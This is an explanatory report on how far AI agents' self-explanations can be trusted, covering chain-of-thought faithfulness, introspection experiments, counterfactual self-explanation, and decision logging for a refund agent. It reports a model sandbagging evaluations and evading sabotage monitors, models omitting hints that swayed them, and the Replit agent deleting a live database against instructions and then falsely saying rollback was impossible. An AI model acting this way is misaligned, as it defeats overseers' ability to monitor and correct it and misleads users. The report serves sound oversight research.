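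Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords, and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. He concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one option and did not ask what had influenced them. The search was also crude, because it counted a keyword whether or not the model relied on the hint. Whatever the reason for the gap, a customer who sees only the final message will often miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

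### When stated reasoning is better evidence

Other results are more favourable to stated reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models name the cues that influenced them significantly more often than ordinary models do, even after adjusting for false positives. The early results from 2023 therefore probably understate how faithfully current models report their reasons.

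There is also good reason to expect stated reasoning to reveal more about how a model reached its answer when the task is hard. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so a hint can change the answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. But suppose an agent has to work out the refund for four flights with different cancellation fees and two currencies. If it can't do this in one go, it has to write down the intermediate amounts and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation, and an engineer can find the line where the agent left out a fee.

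Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, or inserted mistakes into it, to see whether the final answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task. If a planted mistake changes the answer, the model was using that step; otherwise, the step may not have mattered. Even a step the model used explains only part of the result, since the refund calculation can show which fee the agent deducted without showing why it picked that fee table.

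A newer model's reasoning may also be harder to monitor than an older one's. Developers supervise their models partly by checking their stated reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and they call how useful the reasoning is for this its "monitorability". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

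OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and takes this as a sign that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument about long calculations. None of the tests measured whether Astra's reasoning would mislead someone who asked about a refund, but a company that uses a model's stated reasoning to explain its actions should check that reasoning again whenever it changes the model.

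### What a model can report about its own workings

Researchers have to look inside a model to compare its self-report with what happened. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

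The model's explanation was a false account of what it had done, even though its answer was right and the method it described was a good way to add. The same can happen when an agent gives a sensible policy reason for a decision. A reader can confirm that the reason is a good one and still not know whether it influenced the decision.

Lindsey sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The model must also get this information internally rather than by reading its own earlier output. Finally, it must have registered the state in some way before putting it into words. The experiments test this last condition only indirectly.

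The main experiment planted a known state inside the model. Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the activations while the model answered a question. The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model noticed one. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. These results are hard to explain as guessing.

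Ordinary questions worked much less well. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. People normally ask an agent for its reasons in this way, without preparing it first. The successful answers also contained details that the experiment could not verify, such as how the thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent to explain an action. He placed the word "bread" in a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model consulted its earlier internal state. It also means that a model can sincerely claim to have intended something that an experimenter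 planted.

An agent's denial is also weak evidence. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer when asked whether anyone had injected a concept was "no", whether or not anyone had. When the prompt described how a model might access its earlier states, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The information was already present in the model, even though its original answer did not reflect it.

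*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggest it had information an outside observer would lack. Song and colleagues compared what models say about whether a sentence is grammatical with the probabilities they assign to sentences. The models' statements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

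Training may make a model's account of its reasons more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, to see whether the hint changed its answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict this effect, including the new answer. The trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 58.1% of the time after the same kind of training to predict the hint's effect on Qwen3-8B, so a model seems to have an advantage in explaining itself.

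This is the most encouraging result in the area, but it comes from a test with one short hint and one multiple-choice answer, far simpler than a run with dozens of tool calls. It provides little evidence about the self-reports of agents without such training. Li and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, people must always validate these explanations with more rigorous techniques.

### Whether a model can predict what would have changed its answer

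An agent may also explain a decision by describing what would have changed it, such as "If the customer had sent the booking number, I would not have needed the table." Such an explanation is easier to test, because someone can change the input and run the model again.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could change a case so that their own answer would change. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. In the others, it predicted income and house prices. The researchers collected each model's answer for every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where the answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that it would have answered differently, and gave it the altered case in a new session.

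When the researchers set no other condition, the models usually succeeded, averaging 97% on the income task, but they often changed far too much. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered 46% of the time with the largest house the data allowed, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer is true but almost useless, like telling the refund customer that a refund of €10 would not have needed approval.

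When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would make a difference, success on the income task fell to 36%, because the models changed too little to alter the answer. Across all tasks, the models together found the exact smallest change only 14.9% of the time. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed explanations failed under every wording, so unstable answers were not the main reason for the failures.

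*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports the same weakness in different material. In one example, a model had to rewrite a maths problem about jelly beans and brownies so that the answer became 25, but the correct answer to its new version was 22.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are somewhat more optimistic. They tested ten models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each time a model's size doubled, the share of its edits that changed its own answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with a model's general ability. Both results can be right, because the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and Kalyvas and colleagues did not compare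 the edits with the smallest change that would have worked. Reversing the verdict of a film review, often by swapping "terrible" for "great", is also easier than finding the blood pressure at which a diagnosis changes.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that the common practice of asking a model for its reasons first can make its explanations look better while making them less faithful. In one version, they told the models to identify the reasons for their answer before editing the text. The edits then more closely matched the words that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the model's own answer less often. An engineer who asks an agent to "think carefully about your real reasons" may get the same effect.

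### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes, SFist (2025) reports. Lemkin asked the agent to explain and published screenshots of its answers. It called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said that it had "panicked" and had ignored the instruction to show all proposed changes first.

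The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to his post in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes this as a manual recovery and adds that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own description of the feature, which says that a rollback includes "any database changes".

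The agent's statements need to be checked in different ways. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, and he could find the instruction to change nothing in his own messages. The claim about the rollback concerned Replit's software, so he could test it by reading the description or pressing the button. The rollback claim was also the most dangerous, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data or overwritten it.

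Nobody could check the claim that the agent had panicked. A person might write the same thing after such a mistake, and the model had learned from a great deal of text by people. The claim is not evidence of an internal state that caused the deletion, and it did not help prevent another. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, and it gave a number that was not based on any measurement. According to Fortune, the measures that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards included an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan, none of which had anything to do with panic. A more useful explanation of the deletion would have been that the agent had write access to the live database and no check stopped it.

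### Grok and its suspension

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025, X briefly suspended that account. When users asked why, Grok gave several different reasons, including its statements about Israel and Gaza, X's rules on hateful conduct, and a technical fault. Musk wrote that the suspension was an error and that Grok did not know the reason for it.

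The Replit agent was explaining its own act, whereas Grok was explaining a decision that someone or something else had made about its X account. Unless X's software supplied the moderation record, Grok could rely only on what users wrote, what other posts claimed and what would make a plausible reason. It wrote each answer in a new conversation, so nothing kept the answers consistent. A user who asks "Was it because of Gaza?" also suggests an answer. Zhu and colleagues describe a related problem, that explanations developed in dialogue depend on the path the conversation takes.

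The airline's agent is in Grok's position when the customer asks about the supervisor's five-hour delay. The record gives no reason for the delay, but the agent can easily make one up.

Conflicting answers are a useful warning, because they can't all be the full explanation. Consistent answers prove much less. The model that added 36 and 59 might describe the school method every time it is asked, even though it didn't use it.

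### Which claims to pass on, and how to label them

A self-report can still be a good lead. If the airline's agent says it misread €460 as €640, an engineer knows which tool result to look at and can settle the matter in a minute. The engineer then passes on the tool result rather than the self-report.

A claim should be reported as fact only when something other than the agent's own account confirms it. Any other claim should be labeled as unconfirmed, with its source, or left out.

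| Claim in the agent's account | What can confirm it | How to word it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or a check did something | The run record | "According to the run record, a deny rule blocked the export." |
| Another system is in a certain state, such as having no backup | The system itself or its documentation | Before checking: "The agent reported that there is no backup. We have not confirmed this." |
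| The model had a certain reason in mind before it acted | Reasoning stored before the act, which confirms only what the model wrote | "Before it requested the export, the agent wrote that it needed to find the booking." |
| A different input would have changed the result | A written rule, or a new run with that input | Before testing: "The agent predicts that a booking number would have avoided this. We have not tested it." |
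| The agent had a motive, feeling or method that it described only afterwards | Nothing, in ordinary use | "When we asked afterwards, the agent gave this reason. We cannot verify it." |

The words "the agent wrote" matter when reporting stated reasoning, because leaving them out turns a sentence in the record into a cause, as in "The agent exported the table because it needed the booking." The experiments with hints show how often that inference is wrong. A second model finding the agent's self-report convincing does not confirm the report, because that model has only assessed how plausible the text is.

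The label also has to stay with the agent's account when someone copies it. If a support employee pastes "the agent panicked" into a ticket without the words "when we asked afterwards", it will look like a finding to the next reader. It is therefore usually better to leave unverifiable motives out of messages to customers. An engineer or auditor may want to see them, along with the exact question the agent was asked, because a leading question can suggest the answer.

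Sometimes the agent's own account is the only evidence of its reasons. If the model wrote nothing before it requested the customer table and nobody has rerun the case, the airline can say what the agent requested and which rule blocked it, but should say that it does not know why the agent requested the whole table.

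## Recording a run and writing the explanation from the record

An explanation built from a run record can cover only what the software recorded at the time, so whoever builds the workflow has to decide what to store before the first customer asks a question. Suppose the airline raises its approval limit from €500 to €1,000 next summer and keeps no copy of the old rule. An auditor who then reads the refund run will find a €640 payment that waited five hours for an approval it apparently did not need. The reason is no longer in the record, and the agent's own account would be only a self-report.

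### What a check should store

Each decision that a check makes needs an entry in the run record with eight pieces of information:

- the outcome
- the kind of decider: a written rule, a classifier, a second model or a person
- the rule and its version
- the values that the check compared
- the time
- the identifier of the tool call
- whether the action had already taken effect
- any reason the model stated, marked as the model's own statement

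A decision about a tool call can have more than two outcomes. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, records each decision as approved, denied or aborted, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). Anthropic's *Hooks reference* mentions another case, in which Claude Code's auto mode denies a call even though the classifier has produced no verdict. If the entry for such a call read "denied by classifier", an engineer would wrongly think the classifier had found the call dangerous.

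The record should also include some detail about what made each permission decision. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can log one of six sources for each decision: a configuration setting, a hook (a program that the user has set to run at a certain point), or one of four kinds of user response. Two of the user responses are labelled "permanent" and "temporary", which suggests that a user can allow a tool permanently. If so, an "accept" in today's record may come from a choice the user made several weeks ago.

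The check should store the compared values exactly as it read them, along with their source, so that a reader can later catch a misread amount. The call identifier links the request, the decision and the result. If the agent requests the same refund twice and a supervisor approves one of the requests, only the identifier shows which one the airline paid. Timestamps alone may not give the right order, because the clocks of two machines can differ. Claude Code's log entries therefore also include a counter that goes up with each event in a session.

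Whether the action took effect depends on when the check ran. Claude Code can run hooks before a tool call, after a successful call and after a failed one. A check that runs after the refund tool can still withhold the result from the agent, but the money has already gone, whereas blocking the call would have prevented the refund.

The last item needs its label because stated reasoning may not include what influenced the model. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action, tool output and change of state that followed, and pointing out where the intention and the action differ. They also note that explaining why an agent chose one action over another requires a list of the tools it could have used. The software needs to store that list only once per run unless the tools change.

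### The €640 approval as a record

The €640 approval needs two entries, one for the written rule that held the payment and one for the supervisor who released it:

| Field | The rule holds the payment | The supervisor releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Held for approval | Approved |
| Kind of decider | Written rule | Person, refunds supervisor on duty |
| Rule and version | Refund limit, version 7: refunds over €500 need a supervisor | Same rule, which leaves the decision to the supervisor |
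| Values compared | €640, from the booking system, against €500 | The supervisor saw the amount, the booking and the customer's message |
| Time | Monday, 09:12 | Monday, 14:29 |
| Tool call | refund-0417 | refund-0417 |
| Already in effect? | No | No; the payment ran at 14:30 |
| Stated reason | The agent wrote before the call (unverified): "The fare is refundable, so I will refund the full amount." | None entered |

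Without the first entry, the airline would know that a supervisor approved the payment but not why approval was required. Without the second, it couldn't tell whether the five-hour delay was a wait for a person or a software fault. The words "none entered" also help, because an empty field could mean that the software never asked the supervisor for a reason.

The same fields work for the other two checks in the refund run. For the rejected draft, the values compared are the promised 24 hours and the bank's 5 to 10 working days. For the blocked export, the outcome is a refusal, and the entry can quote the deny rule.

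### What the existing standards cover

Engineers can build on three existing kinds of format, but none supplies all eight fields by default.

The oldest is PROV, a vocabulary for describing where things come from, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. Its three basic types are entities, such as a draft reply; activities, such as writing it; and "agents", meaning whoever or whatever is responsible, including people and organisations. Links can show that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one agent acted on behalf of another. An auditor could follow these links from the €640 payment back to the approval, the supervisor and the manager who set the limit. PROV has no ready-made terms for a threshold or a refusal, so the airline would have to define its own. It describes things that happened, so the blocked export has no obvious place in it, and the airline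 would have to record the refusal as an activity.

A 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vineis and colleagues, argues that assigning responsibility for what agents do requires explicit provenance more than better benchmarks. Hu and colleagues have tried their approach only on a proof-of-concept system.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring software common names for what it records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes one kind of span for calling a model and another for running a tool. The tool span has fields for the tool's name, the call identifier and the type of error if the call failed. The call's arguments and result are recorded only if someone turns those fields on. If the airline kept the default settings,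 its record would show that a refund tool ran successfully at 14:30, but the figure of €640 would be missing.

Refused calls are a bigger gap because a call that never ran has no execution to describe. In *Proposal*, project contributor slovingu8688-beep points out that OpenTelemetry has no standard event for an action that a system evaluated and deliberately did not carry out, although auditors often need proof that this happened. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for an evaluation's name, score, label and written explanation, which would suit an output check, but none for a permission rule, a rule's version or an approver.

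The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them in June 2026, still marks them as "Development", and had not officially released them by 21 August. The names they define may therefore change, so a company that stores records for years should note which version it used.

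Policy engines come closest to recording the rule itself. A policy engine is software that holds an organisation's rules in one place and answers requests such as "May this agent pay €640?" Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine whose name does not refer to AI agents, can log each decision with an identifier, the time, the input and the result. If the organisation distributes its rules in numbered bundles, the log also includes the bundle's revision. But the result is often just "false", and the log does not show which of several conditions produced it unless the policy's author makes the rule return a reason. The log also ends with the decision, so it can't show whether the payment went through.

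Vendors have filled some of these gaps in their own ways. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for a policy's identifier, name and version and for the decision (a guardrail is the vendors' usual word for a check). All four are optional, while a risk category and a severity are compulsory, so a valid entry can include a high risk but not the rule. Microsoft also recommends placing the span for a check under the span for the operation it protects, so that readers can easily see which call was checked. NVIDIA sets a "stop" marker on a check's span when the check blocked a request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's entry for a tool call repeats the decision and its source and adds any error message and the size of the result. The separate entry for the permission decision doesn't include the rule or the values compared. If the source is "config", an engineer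 knows that the decision came from a setting but still has to find out which one.

For now, engineers should probably use OpenTelemetry's names where they exist and add the missing fields to the record of every decision. They should then trigger each check on purpose, in both supervised and unattended sessions, to confirm that the refusal appears in the record.

### From the record to an explanation

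When a check settled the outcome, software can write most of the explanation from the decision record with a fixed template, because the template only has to insert the rule, the limit and the amount. Broader questions, such as whether the agent did everything the customer asked and what it based its answer on, concern the whole run. The easy way to answer them is to give the full record to a language model and ask for an explanation. Vineis and colleagues compared that approach with a method of their own, published in September 2026, which restricts what the model can write about. It has six stages:

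1. The method converts the record into a standard sequence of steps. Each observation in it is a user query, a tool input, a tool output, a reflection by the agent, an error or a final response. This separates what the agent wrote from what came back to it from outside.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately. Some concern content that the answer must include, and others concern its form.
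3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by what the agent does next. It also proposes which requirements the record supports with evidence. Every proposal must point to a particular item in the record.
4. Ordinary software discards proposals that point to something missing or to the wrong type of item. An optional further test asks whether the cited text really establishes the requirement.
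5. Software compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and gives each requirement a label.
6. A language model writes the explanation from the resulting report, and may refer only to items in that report.

The evidence falls into two groups. Internal evidence is what the agent itself wrote, such as a reflection or the text it sent to a tool. External evidence is what tools and other software returned. With two possible answers for the behaviour and for each kind of evidence, there are 2³ = 8 combinations:

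| Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded (mismatch) |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence (mismatch) |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence (mismatch) |
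| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition (mismatch) |

A "genuine gap" counts as agreement because the agent has not settled the requirement and has no evidence that would let it do so.

### One mismatch in the refund run

Suppose the refund customer had also asked when the money would arrive. Answering that question would then be one of the requirements. At 14:30 the payment tool returns a confirmation with the amount and the time of payment. The agent next writes its first draft, which promises the money within 24 hours, so it is treating the requirement as settled. The confirmation contains no arrival time, and the agent has written nothing about bank processing before the draft. The requirement is labeled "ungrounded" because it has neither external nor internal evidence.

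The writer can then explain, "The agent promised the money within 24 hours, but nothing in the record up to that point supports this figure." Here the writer claims nothing about what went on inside the model.

Small changes to the example expose two weaknesses in the labels. First, if the agent had written "refunds take a day" in its reasoning before the draft, the requirement could count as "self grounded", which is not a mismatch, even though the only support would be the agent's own statement. Second, suppose the payment tool had returned "5 to 10 working days" and the agent had still promised 24 hours. The record would contain external evidence about the arrival time, and the agent would treat the matter as settled. None of the eight labels means "contradicted", so the method might well report the false promise as "externally grounded". Vineis and colleagues say their method does not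 judge whether the agent's final answer is correct, so the airline would still need its output check.

### How well the method worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on records of 548 runs in which agents answered questions. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Two of the three agents were the researchers' own and used tools such as web search, a calculator and a PDF reader. The third agent's records came from TRAIL, a public collection of agent runs.

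For 32 runs, a human annotator read the original record and filled in the structured report by hand. The researchers then scored the automatic reports by the share of requirements, counted over all steps, that they represented correctly. The method's 32 reports averaged 0.816. Direct prompting, which gave the same model the same record and empty form and asked it to complete everything at once, averaged 0.061 over 31 reports.

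The gap is large, but the measure is strict. A single wrong status, label or reference makes a requirement count as an error at that step, even if the rest of the entry is right, so 0.061 does not mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. The researchers also designed the form themselves, and a model that fills it in badly may still understand roughly what happened.

The method did worst on the TRAIL records, scoring 0.644, compared with 0.904 and 0.842 for the other two agents. According to Vineis and colleagues, the TRAIL records mostly contain the agent's reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside tools. The low score is what one would expect if thin records cause poor reports, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the sample included only eight TRAIL records and they came from a different agent.

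People also judged the finished explanations. They agreed that 73% of the directly prompted narratives contained the essential information, but judged 46% unfaithful to the run. This makes direct prompting risky, because a customer or manager who never sees the record could not tell which narratives were unfaithful.

The paper reports that people rated 22% of direct narratives good overall in a comparison covering 23 narratives, and 31% in an appendix covering 26. It does not explain the discrepancy, but the percentages correspond to five and eight narratives, so three extra favourable ratings would account for it. For the full method, the share was 97%, much higher than either figure.

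Another comparison shows that the improvement came from how the report was produced. The researchers kept the final writing stage the same but gave it a report that a model had filled in directly. People found 90% of the resulting narratives at least partly faithful to that report, but only 48% contained the essential information, compared with 94% for the full method. Checking that an explanation matches its source therefore proves little until somebody has also checked the source.

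Vineis and colleagues wanted to use a second model as a judge to extend the ratings to all the runs. The judge was far more lenient than people. It rated 83% of the direct narratives good overall, while people accepted 22%, and it rejected only 3 of the 18 that people had rejected. It did better on faithfulness when it compared each narrative with the method's structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful to the original run. The published percentages imply that it also rejected about 20 narratives that people had accepted. A company could reasonably use such a judge to decide which explanations a person should check, but not to approve explanations that no one has read.

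Direct prompting also failed to produce a narrative for 99 of the 548 runs, even after up to 20 attempts each, while the method never failed. Some of these failures occurred because the records were too long for the study's free Gemini plan, so a company with a larger allowance should see fewer of them.

Several other limits affect how far the results apply to the refund case. All the tasks involved answering questions, and the paper describes no approvals or permission rules. The human ratings covered runs on only 12 questions. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran the researchers' agents and produced all the explanations, and a stronger model might do much better when prompted directly. The method also relies on a language model to split up the goal and interpret the agent's next action, so the report can contain mistakes that the software checks do not catch.

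An engineer can easily adopt part of the method without the rest, by requiring every sentence of an explanation to cite an item in the record and deleting the sentences that don't. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest a similar "Minimal Explanation Packet", which contains the explanation, the evidence linked to it, and the result of some check on it, such as whether a rerun with the same settings gives the same outcome.

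### Finding the step that went wrong

If a check stopped the run, the decision record shows at which step. A run is harder to explain when it passed every check but still produced a wrong result, for example because the agent deducted the wrong cancellation fee.

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure how well language models find the mistake in such records. Who&When, by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. TRAIL, by Darshan Deshpande and colleagues, contains 148 records with the errors marked by hand. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% at identifying both the location and type of errors.

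These are the benchmarks' original scores, and models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Vineis and colleagues still cited TRAIL in 2026 as evidence that models diagnose such failures unreliably. A company can get a better measure by testing its own model on failed runs whose causes it already knows.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "responsible" means. Suppose the agent opens the wrong fee table at step 3 and ignores a warning about it at step 5, and correcting either step would have saved the run. Under Who&When's definition, step 3 is responsible, but an engineer might prefer to add a check at step 5. An explanation should mention both steps if the reader is going to repair the workflow.

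Researchers are also building tools for this work. Vineis and colleagues describe AgentTrace, which reconstructs a graph of causes from the logs of several agents to find where a failure began, and AgentPex, which uses a model as judge to test whether runs followed safety and formatting requirements. They also cite Mazhar and colleagues, who found that people who look only at the final outcome miss failures caused by contaminated information. These tools are for developers and do not produce explanations for customers. Any tool's finding remains unconfirmed until someone has read the step it identifies or rerun the case with that step corrected.

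### What recording costs

A fuller record costs more to store and can do more harm if the wrong person reads it. OpenTelemetry warns that instructions, messages and outputs are often large and likely to contain personal data. Its reasons for not recording them by default are storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rights. According to Daniel Vaughan, Codex similarly logs the length of users' prompts but redacts their content by default.

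OpenTelemetry describes how a company can record no content, put the content directly in the spans, or store it elsewhere and keep only a reference in the span. It considers the second option suitable mainly where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met, as in testing before release. It recommends the third for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since the company can then give engineers the technical record without the customers' messages.

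The eight fields of a decision record are small by comparison, so the airline can afford to keep them for every run. It should exempt them from sampling, the common practice of storing only a fraction of spans to save money. If it kept one run in ten, it would have no record for nine out of ten customers who asked about a refund.

Deletion creates a similar problem. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so the airline will eventually have to delete the customer's messages and the agent's reasoning. It can still explain the wait after that only if the €640 and the €500 limit are also in the decision record, and only for as long as it has grounds to keep that record. The entry for the blocked export has to include the name of the table and the rule that protected it, but no customer data, because the export never ran.

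## Answering the question of why something did not happen

Even a complete run record supplies only part of the answer to a why-not question, because it lists only what happened. The rest of the answer is a claim about a run that never took place, such as "without the deny rule, the agent would have exported the table". Someone has to work out that claim and test it.

### From the question to the answer

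The work has four steps:

1. Find the foil, and ask the person if it is unclear.
2. Find where the run left the path to the foil, which is the last step at which the foil was still possible.
3. Name the smallest difference that would have led to the foil.
4. Check that the foil would then have happened.

The first step often takes one short question that offers the likely foils, such as "Did you expect us to send the money earlier, or the bank to pay it in sooner?" An automatic message has to be written without the reader's answer, so it should state the assumed foil ("If you expected the money the same day ..."). The reader can then notice if the assumption is wrong.

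The fourth step is easy to skip. Suppose an engineer asks why the airline's agent did not export the customer table. The foil is a finished export, the run left the path to it at the deny rule, and the smallest difference is the absence of that rule. But the agent's database account may be able to read only one customer's data at a time. In that case, the agent would have received an error even without the rule, and removing the rule would have weakened the airline's security without making the export possible.

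### Six ways for something not to happen

The second step depends on how the foil failed to happen. There are six main possibilities:

| What became of the foil | What to look for | Example at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered | No mention in the agent's reasoning or tool calls | The agent never mentions a travel voucher |
| Considered and rejected | A mention in the stated reasoning, followed by another choice | The agent writes that it could ask for the booking number, then decides to search |
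| Not available to the agent | No suitable tool on the list for that run | The agent has no tool for same-day bank transfers |
| Attempted and stopped | A tool call and a refusal by a check | A deny rule blocks the export |
| Attempted and failed | A tool call and an error | The bank's software times out during a payment |
| Done but not seen | A successful result that did not reach the person | The confirmation email is in the customer's spam folder |

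Checking these from the bottom of the table up is quickest, because the upper rows take more judgement. If the foil did happen, the person only needs to know where to find the result, and a refusal or an error is easy to find in the record.

The first row is the hardest to establish, because a model can consider something without writing it down. An engineer can say only that the record has no sign of a voucher. If the agent's instructions don't mention vouchers either, that gap is more useful to investigate than any theory about the model's thinking, because the engineer can add a mention and see what changes. The second row relies on reasoning the agent stated, so the answer should keep the words "the agent wrote". For the third row, the engineer should read the tool list rather than ask the agent, which may be wrong, as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

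### What counts as the smallest difference

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami generated why-not explanations for a system that reached each output by a path of conditions. Several paths can lead to the output a person expected, so their method returned the one with the fewest differences from the path the system had taken. Suppose the airline pays a refund immediately if it is €500 or less, or if the customer has both a business-class ticket and frequent-flyer status. A customer who is owed €640 and has neither is one condition away from the first path and two from the second, so the explanation would mention the amount. Counting conditions is crude, though, because it treats a large change the same as a trivial one and ignores whether anyone could make the change.

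Lim and his colleagues then tested what people learned about the system from different explanations. People who received "why" explanations understood it better than people who received "why not" explanations, probably because a "why" explanation lists all the conditions on the path, while a "why not" explanation lists only those that would have to change. Someone who sees only those conditions has to work out the rest of the rule. That matters to an engineer who wants to predict the system's next output, but much less to a customer who wants to know about one refund.

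A more exact definition comes from Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, which turns Peter Lipton's idea of explaining only the difference into mathematics. It uses a structural model, in which each variable gets its value either from outside the model or from an equation over other variables. The cause of "this rather than that" is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is one or more variables, x their actual values and y the values they would need. The pair has to meet five conditions:

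- X = x is at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not occur.
- In some other situation that the model allows, X = y is at least part of a cause of the foil.
- The values in x and y have nothing in common.
- The pair leaves out no further difference that meets these conditions.

Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders by their features. It labels a picture "bee" if the animal has six legs, five compound eyes, four wings and a stinger, and "fly" if it has the same legs and eyes but two wings and no stinger. When someone asks why a picture was labeled "bee" and not "fly", the answer needs to mention only the stinger and the wings, because the legs and eyes are the same for both. Miller proves that if an explanation includes all the differences, changing those features to the values they have in the foil (here, "fly") makes the foil true and the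 fact ("bee") false.

The word "all" is important here. Miller calls it a satisfactory answer to say that the picture is a bee because it has four wings instead of two. That difference is real, but the program returns "unknown" for any combination that is not in its table, so it would not classify a picture with two wings and a stinger as a fly. The answer therefore fails the fourth step.

The third condition covers foils that could never happen. If no situation in the model leads to the foil, there is no difference to report, and Miller thinks the answer should only say that the foil is infeasible. For example, if an airline's payment software cannot handle cash, the airline should tell a customer who wanted to pay cash about that limit and leave out the approval rule.

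Miller also distinguishes questions about an imagined foil from questions about something that happened in another case, such as an earlier large refund that took only an hour. The second kind is often easier to answer because the airline can compare two records. If the airline changed its rules or its model between the two refunds, that change, rather than the customer's data, may explain the difference.

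### Forcing the alternative into the plan

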